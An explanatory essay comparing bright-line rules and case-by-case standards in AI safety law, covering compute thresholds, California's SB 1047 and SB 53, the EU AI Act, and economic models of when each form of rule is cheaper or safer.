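# Case-by-case judgment versus bright-line rules in AI safety regulation

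## What separates a bright-line rule from a standard

AI safety laws and regulations require companies to guard against severe harm from the AI models they build. These requirements can be written as bright-line rules or as standards. "Models trained with more than 10^26 operations must be reported" is a bright-line rule. (Operations are the arithmetic steps that computers carry out while a model learns from data.) An official applies it by comparing one number with another. "Developers must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe" is a standard. To apply it, an official must judge what precautions this developer should have taken with this model.

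Both commands have real counterparts. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recounts that the Biden administration's executive order on AI required developers to report the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for any model above the 10^26 line. Fortune (2024) reported that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of powerful models to take "reasonable care" against severe harm such as mass casualties.

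Legal scholars call the first form a bright-line rule and the second a standard, and they were arguing over the two long before AI. AI makes the choice harder because few people, in companies or in government, can tell whether a precaution is adequate, and because a company that knows where the line is can rearrange its affairs to stay on the convenient side of it.

### Rules, standards and principles

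A bright-line rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix in advance, so that applying it takes little more than checking a fact. The usual example is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) explains that only the speed affects the result, so a driver breaks the law by going faster than 65, whatever the weather. A standard, such as "drive prudently," is a command whose content is worked out when someone applies it to a case. A court would have to consider the fog, the traffic and the road to decide whether a driver had been prudent.

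That decision is partly a moral one. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a grocery store with a spill on its floor. A court may consider data on how quickly stores usually mop up, but the data do not settle how quickly this store should have done it. Some standards do rely on custom, though. Korobkin mentions "commercial reasonableness", which refers to what others in the same business do. An AI developer would satisfy a duty to match its rivals by being no more careless than they are, whereas a duty that weighs costs against benefits could put the whole industry in breach.

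A principle is a broadly worded duty that states an aim and leaves the means to the regulated firm. A haulage company with a duty to "run a safe fleet" might fit speed limiters or shorten its drivers' shifts. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its sample principle is that such systems "should be safe and secure", and its sample rule is that developers must test a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Policymakers settle the content of a rule while drafting it. Under a principle, the firm settles the content when it acts, and the regulator then checks whether the firm's conduct fits the aim. Principles and standards overlap, and the paper counts "drive at a reasonable speed" as a principle. They differ in who interprets them first. With a standard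 such as a duty of reasonable care, the focus is on the court or official who will decide the case, while with a principle it is on the firm, which has to turn the aim into procedures before anyone checks.

Many rules contain a threshold, a number that decides whether the rule applies or whether someone has broken it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a comparison between some quantity and a set value, with more scrutiny for entities above that value. For example, it cites a rule that exempts US businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain recordkeeping duties. The duty that a threshold triggers can still be vague. A law that says "Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must take reasonable care" uses a bright line to decide who is covered and a standard to define what they must do.

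The quantity in a threshold is usually a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the risk itself. Speed stands in for danger on the road, and training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, stands in for what the model may be able to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as a pragmatic though indirect choice, since regulators can quantify it and nobody can train a frontier model without it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* notes that compute is reliable to measure but may track risk poorly, while data on how people use a released model may track risk well but be hard to collect. Even a direct test of a model's abilities yields a proxy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that when companies tie stronger safeguards to a level of dangerous capability, they use capability in place of any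 statement of how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Someone also has to check the fact that determines whether a rule applies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Because a rule depends only on a proxy for harm, it produces errors of over-inclusion, where it covers a harmless case, and under-inclusion, where it misses a harmful one.

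| Rule | Harmless but caught (over-inclusion) | Harmful but missed (under-inclusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive no faster than 65 mph | 70 mph on an empty, dry motorway | 60 mph in thick fog |
| Make no noise above 100 decibels after 10 p.m. | A louder party with no neighbour in earshot | A stereo at 99 decibels by an open window, next to a sleeper |
| Fit a given safety device to every product of one type | A product whose design makes the device redundant | A product with the device and a different, worse fault |
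| Report every model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A very large model with no dangerous abilities | A model below the line that becomes dangerous with heavy computation at the time of use |

The stereo and the redundant device are Korobkin's cases. Korobkin adds that the noise rule may even make nights louder, because revellers who know where the line is have reason to go right up to it. The missed model in the bottom row reflects a gap that *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies in existing compute thresholds, which count the computation used to train a model but not inference, the computation it performs when people use it. California's legislature conceded that SB 53, the frontier AI law it passed in 2025, is under-inclusive too. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,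 may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

How much an error matters depends on what the rule requires. A ban on leaving any rubbish in a park covers biodegradable scraps that would do no damage, but Korobkin regards the harm from this over-inclusion as minor because picnickers can easily carry scraps home. On the same reasoning, a compute threshold can acceptably cover many harmless models if crossing it triggers a short report, but not if it triggers a ban on release.

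Standards can be over- or under-inclusive when applied. Schuett and colleagues write that principles are usually neither, which is true of their wording. But Korobkin argues that adjudicators make mistakes, save themselves effort and sometimes pursue their own agendas, and that drivers who have seen courts punish harmless speeds will drive more slowly than safety requires. Misapplied standards are also harder to spot than misapplied rules, and so harder to correct on appeal. A standard is therefore only as accurate as the people applying it, and accuracy is hard to achieve in a field as short of expertise as AI safety.

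### When lawmakers supply the content, and how much of it

The Harvard legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards only by when a legal command gets its content: before people act for a rule, and afterwards for a standard. He did this partly to compare what each costs to write and apply. He treated precision, meaning how finely a command distinguishes one case from another, as a separate question, so a rule can be complex and a standard can be simple.

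*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a later survey, uses pollution as its example. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. The list would still be a rule if it had five thousand entries, with separate limits for each river and season, because a factory could look up what it may release beforehand. The standard would still be a standard whether the court's inquiry took a single afternoon or years of expert evidence.

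Complex rules and simple standards are both common. US biosafety guidance, which Schuett and colleagues cite as rule-based, sorts biological agents into levels and prescribes containment measures for each, including where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. In a small negligence claim, by contrast, the court hears modest evidence, without expert studies, and decides whether the defendant was careful enough. Kaplow observes that tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked to decide the appropriate tax or safety measures. An AI law that prescribed a separate test for each dangerous ability, with pass marks that varied according to who would have access to the model, would be a complex rule. One that prohibited releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk, enforced by an official who reads a ten-page summary, would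 be a simple standard.

The complexity of AI is therefore a reason for detailed law, but not for standards in particular, because it does not tell lawmakers when to supply the detail. The case for waiting rests mainly on the prospect of knowing more later. Korobkin makes the version of this argument that fits AI best. As technology improves, a safety device that was not worth its cost one year may be worth it the next, and a duty to take cost-justified precautions adjusts without an amendment. Kaplow answers that lawmakers can revise rules too, and that law in heavily rule-governed fields such as tax does not change slowly compared with negligence law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for such revision, warning that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year. Kaplow also argues against waiting on the ground that a court's refinements improve conduct only to the extent that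 people could predict them when they acted.

How much of a law's content is settled before people act is a matter of degree, and it doesn't depend only on the statute's wording. Kaplow treats a ban on "hazardous" releases as essentially a rule if everyone knows that courts will follow a particular government study of which substances are dangerous. Precedent can have a similar effect. In one of Korobkin's examples, the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Once courts hold, based on an earlier decision, that an apartment without heat always fails, that part of the standard has become a rule. A rule can also become more like a standard, as when judges excuse speeding drivers so often that nobody can tell what the limit is. In AI, a "reasonable care" standard would become more like a rule if a regulator announced that it would accept one particular testing protocol.

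A regulator can decide what a standard requires in a particular case before any harm occurs. Kaplow notes that with licences, the difference between setting the law's content in advance and setting it later may be moot, because the decision comes before the activity. A regulator that reviews each model before release is applying a standard case by case and can still prevent a disaster. By contrast, a court hearing a negligence suit acts after the damage and protects the public mainly by deterring the next developer.

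### Three places where an AI law makes the choice

An AI law has to define which companies it covers, state what they must do, and establish how officials or courts will judge compliance. Lawmakers can choose a rule or a standard for each of these, so the label "rules-based" rarely fits a whole statute.

The Biden order was almost entirely a bright-line rule. A compute threshold determined whether it applied, the duty was to report, and an official could check compliance by seeing whether the report had arrived. The order did not require the reported results to meet any particular level.

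SB 1047 mixed rules and standards. According to an analysis for the California State Senate, an early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that one could reasonably expect to perform as well, so even coverage was partly a matter of judgment. The duties leaned towards standards. In Inside Global Tech's summary, developers had to take reasonable care over safeguards, and could not use or provide a model if they found unreasonable risks of critical harm. But the bill also set a bright-line rule that developers keep their test results for as long as the model was available plus five years.

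SB 53 combines bright-line rules and standards in a different way. In addition to a compute threshold, it defines "large" frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents, according to BillTrack50. Its central duty reads like a principle. Large developers must write, implement and publish a framework describing how they approach matters such as building national and international standards into their practice, according to the CalMatters digest, but they can choose much of the substance. Checking compliance also involves both forms. The state's Attorney General can easily see whether a company has published a framework. But the ban on false statements about risk has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, and applying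 that exception requires weighing the circumstances.

Keeping the three places apart also helps diagnose failures. A stricter duty of care would not have caught a dangerous model that fell below the coverage threshold, and moving the threshold would not have fixed careless testing by a developer who was already covered.

### What would count as a better safety outcome

Harm is a weak measure of whether rules or standards work better, at least over any period that a legislature is likely to wait, even though reducing harm is the obvious goal. California's SB 53 includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people in its definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 1047 set its figure for property damage at $500 million. Events of that size are too rare to provide much basis for comparison.

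Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year under one law and 0.5% under another. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 90%, under the first law and 0.995^10, or about 95%, under the second. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence about which law is safer, even though the second halves the annual risk. Aviation regulators have an easier time because, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they can draw on historical data and known ways in which aircraft fail. They also have an agreed target for the most serious failures, a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites that figure and finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

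Evaluators therefore have to rely on events that come before the harm. One measure is how soon somebody notices a dangerous fault and tells the people who can act on it. This depends a good deal on what the law counts as an incident. SB 1047, as recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, counted certain events that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, so a near miss could qualify. SB 53 counts some kinds of incident only when they cause actual harm, so the state learns of those problems later. Raw totals mislead in any case, since a rise in reports can mean that models are failing more often or that companies have become more candid.

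Fewer dangerous releases would be another sign of success, if people agreed on which releases were dangerous. Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. European transport regulation sets a common baseline by requiring new systems to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. Without a common baseline for AI, two companies could assess the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A law that blocked every release would also reduce the number of dangerous releases to zero, so a fair comparison has to include the harmless models that the law blocked.

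## When rules cost less than standards, and when they do not

With a rule, lawmakers work out in advance, and only once, what AI developers must do. Under a standard, developers and officials repeat much of that work for each new model. Kaplow's 1992 economic comparison is mainly about whether the large initial cost of a rule is smaller than the combined later costs of a standard.

### Three costs and a break-even point

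Kaplow counts the cost of writing a command, the cost to firms of finding out what it requires, and the cost to officials or courts of applying it. A rule usually costs more to write than a standard because lawmakers must decide in advance how to treat many situations. Korobkin observes that lawmakers setting a speed limit have to think about someone driving at 75 mph in dry daylight, at the same speed in bad weather, at a higher speed on a dry road, and so on. They don't have to work through these cases if they write "drive prudently" instead.

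The other two costs are usually lower under a rule. In another of Korobkin's examples, a manufacturer wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law permits dumping "where reasonable", the firm may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of alternatives to predict what a court would accept. Reading even a moderately complex rule would probably cost less. (If "reasonable" only means what others in the trade do, though, the firm can copy them, and the standard may be cheaper.) Officials also settle disputes more cheaply under a rule, since they do not have to decide what the facts mean in law.

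In a simplified form, the comparison needs five quantities:

- n is the number of decisions that the command governs before it goes out of date.
- W is how much more the rule costs to write than the standard.
- L is how much less a firm spends, per decision, on finding out what the rule requires.
- p is the share of decisions that an official or court examines.
- A is how much less each examination costs under the rule.

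The rule saves L + pA on each decision, so it is cheaper overall when the number of decisions, n, exceeds W / (L + pA).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule on releasing frontier models costs $20 million to write and a standard costs $2 million. Each release decision costs $0.2 million under the rule and $1 million under the standard, counting both the firm's costs and those of an official who examines every release. Leaving out errors and litigation, the rule saves $0.8 million per decision and recovers the extra $18 million after 18/0.8 = 22.5 decisions, which takes nine months if developers make 30 such decisions a year.

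| How long the rule stays valid | Decisions | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 15 | $23 million | $17 million |
| One year | 30 | $26 million | $32 million |

The result also depends on how often officials examine a release. Suppose $0.5 million of the saving comes from firms spending less to find out what they must do, and $0.3 million from officials spending less to examine what firms did. If officials examine only one release in ten, the saving falls to $0.53 million per release and the break-even point rises to about 34 releases, partly because a standard costs officials little if they rarely apply it.

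### Adding harm to the calculation

These cost comparisons leave out the purpose of the law, which is to make firms more careful. Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, restates Kaplow's model in terms of who learns the law. If nobody would learn the law, whether it is a rule or a standard, the legislature can compare the one-off cost of writing a rule with the cost of court proceedings after accidents. But people may look up a rule when they would not pay a lawyer to predict how a court will apply a standard. The rule then has a further benefit, because informed people take better precautions.

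Kaplow gives the example of detailed rules about which roads vehicles carrying hazardous cargo may use. Most drivers never carry such cargo and ignore the rules, while firms that carry it regularly learn them, so the rules can work even though hardly anyone reads them. Frontier developers resemble those firms, but they have lawyers and a great deal at stake, so they would study a standard closely too. That rules are easier to learn therefore probably matters less for them than it would for thousands of small firms.

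Differences in harm can easily outweigh differences in administrative cost. If H is the extra expected harm per decision under the rule (negative if the rule is safer), the rule saves L + pA − H per decision. If the hypothetical rule allowed one more $500 million disaster (SB 1047's figure) in every 625 releases than the standard would, H would be $0.8 million and the rule's advantage would disappear. If it prevented one more in every 625, the advantage would double. At 30 releases a year, that is a difference of one disaster in about 21 years, which no legislature could measure before choosing.

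Posner objects that the model requires far more information than lawmakers have. They would have to estimate, among other things, the cost of legal advice, the chance of an accident when people know the law and when they do not, and the price of precautions. A legislature that held hearings thorough enough to supply these estimates would know enough to write the rule. If it relies on rough guesses instead, someone has to explain why those guesses are good enough for choosing between a rule and a standard but not for choosing the law's content. Posner adds that legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws.

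This objection is strong against anyone who expects the formula to give a precise answer, but weaker against someone who uses it only to judge whether a fact favors rules or standards. A legislature can know that there will be dozens of major releases a year, not thousands, and that test methods change every few months, even if it has no idea which tests are adequate.

### Where frontier AI falls

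Korobkin argues that rules suit areas where the same dispute keeps recurring, because lawmakers then spread the cost of writing the rule over many cases. The break-even point depends on the number of decisions the law covers, not the number of firms. Few companies build frontier models, which favours standards if the law covers only a few decisions by each company. But a law that covered major updates and internal use, as well as public releases, might govern hundreds of decisions by a handful of developers. Lawmakers' choice of what the law covers therefore affects whether a rule or a standard is cheaper.

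The differences between models also favour standards, though perhaps less than they first seem to. A developer that lets anyone download a model cannot use the same safeguards as one that keeps the model on its own servers. Lawmakers can write more categories into a rule, which raises W, or leave it coarse, which is likely to raise H. A single standard can cover all the cases. But if the cases are so different, developers will learn little from decisions about other models, and the cost of finding out what the standard requires will stay high.

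Fast obsolescence is the most damaging of these conditions for a detailed rule, as the six-month case in the table shows, but the extent of the damage depends on how much an amendment costs. In the invented example, the rule saves $12 million in operating costs every six months. If an amendment costs $4 million, the rule has cost $6 million more than the standard after the first six months but $2 million less by the end of the year. If each revision costs as much as the original law, the rule never becomes cheaper than the standard. Detailed rules could therefore work well for an agency that can update a technical schedule quickly, even when the same rules would be a mistake for a legislature that has to pass a new statute each time.

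The last condition is that some harms are too large for the responsible firm to compensate afterwards. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, point out that lawsuits do not work well when a firm's risk-taking endangers a whole industry or economy, because the firm could not pay for the damage. A developer worth $10 billion that caused $100 billion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the prospect of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. This is a good argument for regulating before release, but not for choosing rules over standards, since a licensing official can also apply a standard before release. Kaplow adds that examining a case in detail is more valuable than usual when the decision concerns future conduct, because it directly affects that conduct.

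On cost alone, then, detailed technical rules seem poorly suited to frontier AI, but this argument does not extend to simple rules. Suppose a duty to report every model above a set threshold costs $3 million to write, only $1 million more than a standard, and saves the same $0.8 million per decision. The rule would pay for itself by the second decision, so it would hardly matter if it were out of date within the year.

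### When only the firm knows what safety costs

In Kaplow's model, lawmakers can learn the cost of precautions by paying for research, but often only the firm knows it. Kotowski and colleagues examine what happens when a regulator knows how much the public gains from extra care, but not what the care costs each firm, and has to set one requirement for everybody. A regulator writing a rule must guess those costs, while one using a standard can watch what firms do before deciding what to require. But under a standard, firms act before they know the requirement, so some spend too much and others have to make expensive corrections.

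The paper's main example has many small firms. Extra care by one firm is worth 0.5 to the public. It costs a low-cost firm 0.1 and a high-cost firm 1, and changing course later costs 0.05. The share of low-cost firms is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Care therefore costs 0.55 on average, more than it is worth, so a regulator who must write a rule now will not require it, and the public gains nothing. Under a standard, low-cost firms take care from the start, because each sees its own low cost as a sign that many others have low costs too, while high-cost firms wait. The regulator then observes how many firms took care and requires it of everyone if the share is above 55%. The expected gain is 0.076 per firm, after subtracting the cost of changing course.

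The standard has that advantage because the regulator starts out knowing little about firms' costs. When the paper changes its example so that the share of low-cost firms is more likely to be near one half, the gain from the standard falls to 0.046. A regulator who already had a good idea of firms' costs would have less to learn by waiting.

Frontier AI has a few large firms, and large firms behave differently. A small firm cannot influence the requirement, but a firm that makes up most of the market knows that the regulator is watching it in particular. If it takes little care, the regulator may conclude that care is expensive. Kotowski and colleagues prove that in the extreme case of a single firm with two possible levels of care, low-cost and high-cost firms start out by behaving identically, so the regulator learns nothing from the firm's first move. (They note that a wider range of choices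 can restore some of the information.)

A large firm can also exploit the cost of changing course by delaying care until requiring it is no longer worthwhile. In another set of values from the paper, care is worth 0.75 and costs either 0.1 or 1. If we also assume that the firm has a 90% chance of having low costs and that correcting its conduct later adds 0.7 to the cost, a rule requiring care from the start has an expected cost of 0.19 and a net benefit of 0.56. Under a standard, the firm takes no care and waits. Forcing it to change later would have an expected cost of 0.89, more than the benefit of 0.75, so a regulator who weighs costs and benefits lets it carry on.

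If a safeguard has to be built in during training, an AI developer could train the model without it and then argue at the review that retraining would be out of proportion to the risk. This tactic would work less well with a filter that the developer can add in an afternoon. The case for rules is therefore strongest where a safeguard is valuable, probably cheap and hard to add later. However, the economic model does not favour rules for every large firm. In a middle range of correction costs, a standard can be better even with only one firm, because a low-cost firm that has started taking care finds it cheaper to continue than to stop, while a high-cost firm stops.

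Rules are immune to this kind of posturing in Kotowski and colleagues' model, where the regulator forms its opinion of firms' costs before the first move, but real developers can exaggerate their costs at the hearings that come before a rule. The model also assumes that the regulator knows what extra care is worth. Kotowski and colleagues concede that this may be a formidable requirement even for bank capital, and it is surely harder to meet for AI, where people disagree about the size of the risk that a safeguard would reduce.

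### When enforcement is weak

Kotowski and colleagues also assume that everyone obeys the final requirement. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, start from the concern that people may not obey. Economists usually advise governments to tax a harmful activity, so that people who value it highly can pay to continue, but governments often limit or ban it instead. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the cost of enforcement is crucial to understanding why.

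They use the example of selling alcohol on Sundays. A special Sunday tax would be more refined than a ban, but shops could record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to check the books to catch them. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open, and neighbours who see it open can complain.

In their model, an official pursues a case only if winning is worth more to the official than the cost of finding and proving the violation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a win is worth 5, proving either violation costs 3, finding an unpaid tax costs another 4, and finding a breach of the ban costs nothing. The official will enforce the ban, because 5 is more than 3, but not the tax, because 5 is less than 7. If a win were worth 8, the official would enforce both, and the tax would be better because it lets the valuable businesses continue.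 But raising the reward has a risk, since officials with a lot to gain from convictions may bring bad cases.

Glaeser and Shleifer compare bans with taxes, but they extend their reasoning to bright-line rules in general, and it applies fairly naturally to AI. A standard such as "take reasonable care" resembles the tax because an official has to search a company's records to find a breach. An agency that cannot do this would have to choose between a crude rule and no enforcement, however good the standard is on paper. Whether AI regulators have the staff to do it is a separate question.

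The argument holds only under two conditions. The first is that the crude rule does less damage than leaving the activity alone. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the unregulated industry does more harm than good, so even shutting it down would be an improvement. Few people would accept that assumption for AI as a whole, so the argument supports inexpensive crude duties much better than crude bans. The second condition is that violations are easy to see, because a bright line in the statute does not by itself make enforcement cheap. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, as California's SB 53 requires, but outsiders cannot see how much computation went into a training run, and regulators currently rely on developers' own figures.

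Glaeser and Shleifer also admit that crude limits encourage evasion. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed through elaborate swap contracts with foreign firms. But Glaeser and Shleifer argue that more complex regulation can turn out even worse where enforcement is poor.

### Predictability, equal treatment and accountability

Lawyers were debating rules and standards before economists began to analyse their costs, and some of the lawyers' reasons are hard to quantify. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher of law Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even when it does not serve its purpose. A restaurant that bans dogs to keep them from annoying diners also turns away quiet dogs. A doorman who let quiet dogs in would be following the rule's purpose instead of the rule. On Schauer's account, the choice is largely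 about power, because a rule takes decisions away from the doorman. That is sensible if the owner has reason to distrust the doorman's judgment, but not if the doorman knows more about dogs than the owner does.

In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that rules let people plan, lead officials to treat like cases alike regardless of who is asking, and let the public see what the policy is and whom to blame for it. He also warns that rules can lead officials to exercise discretion in secret. Officials who find a rule absurd may quietly stop enforcing it, and the public then has less control over them than it would have under an open standard.

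Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* collects complaints that American agencies are too vague and that they are too rigid. A congressional study accused the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, of using vague standards that allowed "unbridled discretion". A federal court ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider requests for exceptions to its rules on radio channels. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has generally favored precision and has urged agencies, including the parole commission and bank regulators, to put their policies into rules.

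Diver distinguishes three qualities that people tend to confuse when they praise a law for being precise. A command is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it easily, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. Diver's example is a rule, in force when the article came out in 1983, that made American airline pilots stop flying at 60. It was transparent and accessible but not very congruent, since it grounded many pilots who were still safe. "No person may pilot a commercial airplane if he poses an unreasonable risk" may be more congruent, but different officials will interpret it differently. Tables combining age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might be both transparent and congruent, but they would be laborious to use.

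Compromises tend to move the difficulty elsewhere. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 brings back the vagueness. A standard that lists factors such as age, alertness and experience gives little guidance unless it weights them, and weights make it harder to use or less accurate. Diver concludes that moral principles alone cannot settle the choice, because each quality of a rule serves a different principle. Transparency helps officials treat people equally, yet a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be transparent but still indefensible. Diver proposes estimating the costs and benefits of each wording and choosing the one with the greatest net benefit, but Posner doubts anyone can do that kind of calculation.

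Diver suggests a way to approximate some of the numbers, though it is expensive. A sample of the people who will use a rule apply it to a set of imaginary cases. How often they agree with one another measures transparency, how often they agree with the policymaker measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. Before passing a "reasonable care" duty for AI, a government could test it this way by giving several assessors the same safety file to judge separately. If half approved the release and half refused it, developers could not predict what the duty required, and two companies with equally safe models could not expect equal treatment.

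## Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers in the EU and California use training compute to decide which models and developers their laws cover, in large part because it doesn't take a panel of assessors to determine whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. But compute is only a proxy for danger. In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released figures suggesting that some of the most capable models fall below California's threshold.

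### How to count operations

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

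training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below a line of 10^26. With 84 trillion tokens it would be just above. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A model with two trillion parameters that used 200 billion at a time would get the same result.)

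A regulator with access to the developer's records can check the reported compute against the hardware. Suppose a developer reported using 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train a model on 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and ran them at 40% of capacity. Together the chips would perform 10^19 operations per second, so training would take 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days. If the records showed 200 days of work on the model, the regulator would want the developer to account for the other 89.

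Whether a model this close to the line crosses it depends on what counts as training. The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, the later stage that includes practice at solving problems and following instructions. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. If pre-training is 99% of the hypothetical model's total, that total is 9.7 × 10^25 and the model stays below the line. At 90%, the total is 1.07 × 10^26 and the model crosses it. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) together with the original run.

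Other computation is harder to assign to a particular model. Developers increasingly use one model to write training text for another, and Epoch AI notes that regulatory frameworks often leave this computation out. A model with a trillion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so writing ten trillion tokens of training text takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. Adding those to the hypothetical model's count would put it well over the threshold.

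### Scope triggers in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra obligations on its developer. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" under California's SB 53, but most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, a category defined by revenue.

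| Law or order | Training compute | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 | None needed for the presumption | In force |
| California SB 53, duties of all frontier developers | More than 10^26 | None | In force |
| California SB 53, duties of large frontier developers | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | In force |
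| Biden executive order, reporting duties | More than 10^26 | A lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked |

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's because all three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the model's computation cost more than $100 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

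The hypothetical model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations would therefore face systemic-risk duties in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California. The two legislatures chose different thresholds, and neither had to be mistaken, because training compute has no natural dividing point.

### What compute has in its favour

Developers know a model's approximate training compute before they start, because they have to choose its size, gather the data and reserve the chips. No test of the model's abilities can give a result that early. Because SB 53 uses a compute threshold, it can apply to a developer before training is finished. The California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines developers to include anyone who has begun training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold.

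A model's training compute is also easy to check, at least for someone with the records. Engineers who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree on how many parameters it has and how many tokens it was trained on.

Most small firms fall below a high compute threshold because they cannot afford to reach it. The hypothetical training run takes about 67 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $133 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and data. A university laboratory or a company that adapts someone else's model for dentists could tell without legal advice that the law does not apply to it.

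*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute on these grounds, but only as a first filter. In its proposal, crossing the threshold leads to notification and closer scrutiny, such as model tests and a risk assessment, and the results help decide which safeguards the developer needs. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold and add other measures. Such a filter does little damage when it catches a harmless model, but nobody examines a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the threshold should be judged mainly by how many dangerous models it misses.

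### Models at the frontier, below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them could have wrongly assumed that the law covered some models.

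The counting rules do not account for this. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figures include post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But its models below the threshold are not "frontier models", so duties specific to frontier models do not apply to them.

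The disclosure shows that the definition fails by California's own criterion, although Kaplan gave no figure for each model and a model can advance the frontier without being dangerous. The state's technology department must review the definition every year so that it "applies to foundation models at the frontier", in the words of the statute, but the definition leaves out several of the year's leading models. The disclosure came in time for the department's first recommendations, which are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

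Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this progress from the outside. Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within months or years, so researchers cannot simply compare old and new scores. The paper fits a statistical model to results from many benchmarks and places models and tests on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never given the same test. It estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about one-sixth of the previous year's amount.

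At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take:

- 1.7 × 10^25 after one year
- 2.8 × 10^24 after two years
- 4.6 × 10^23 after three years

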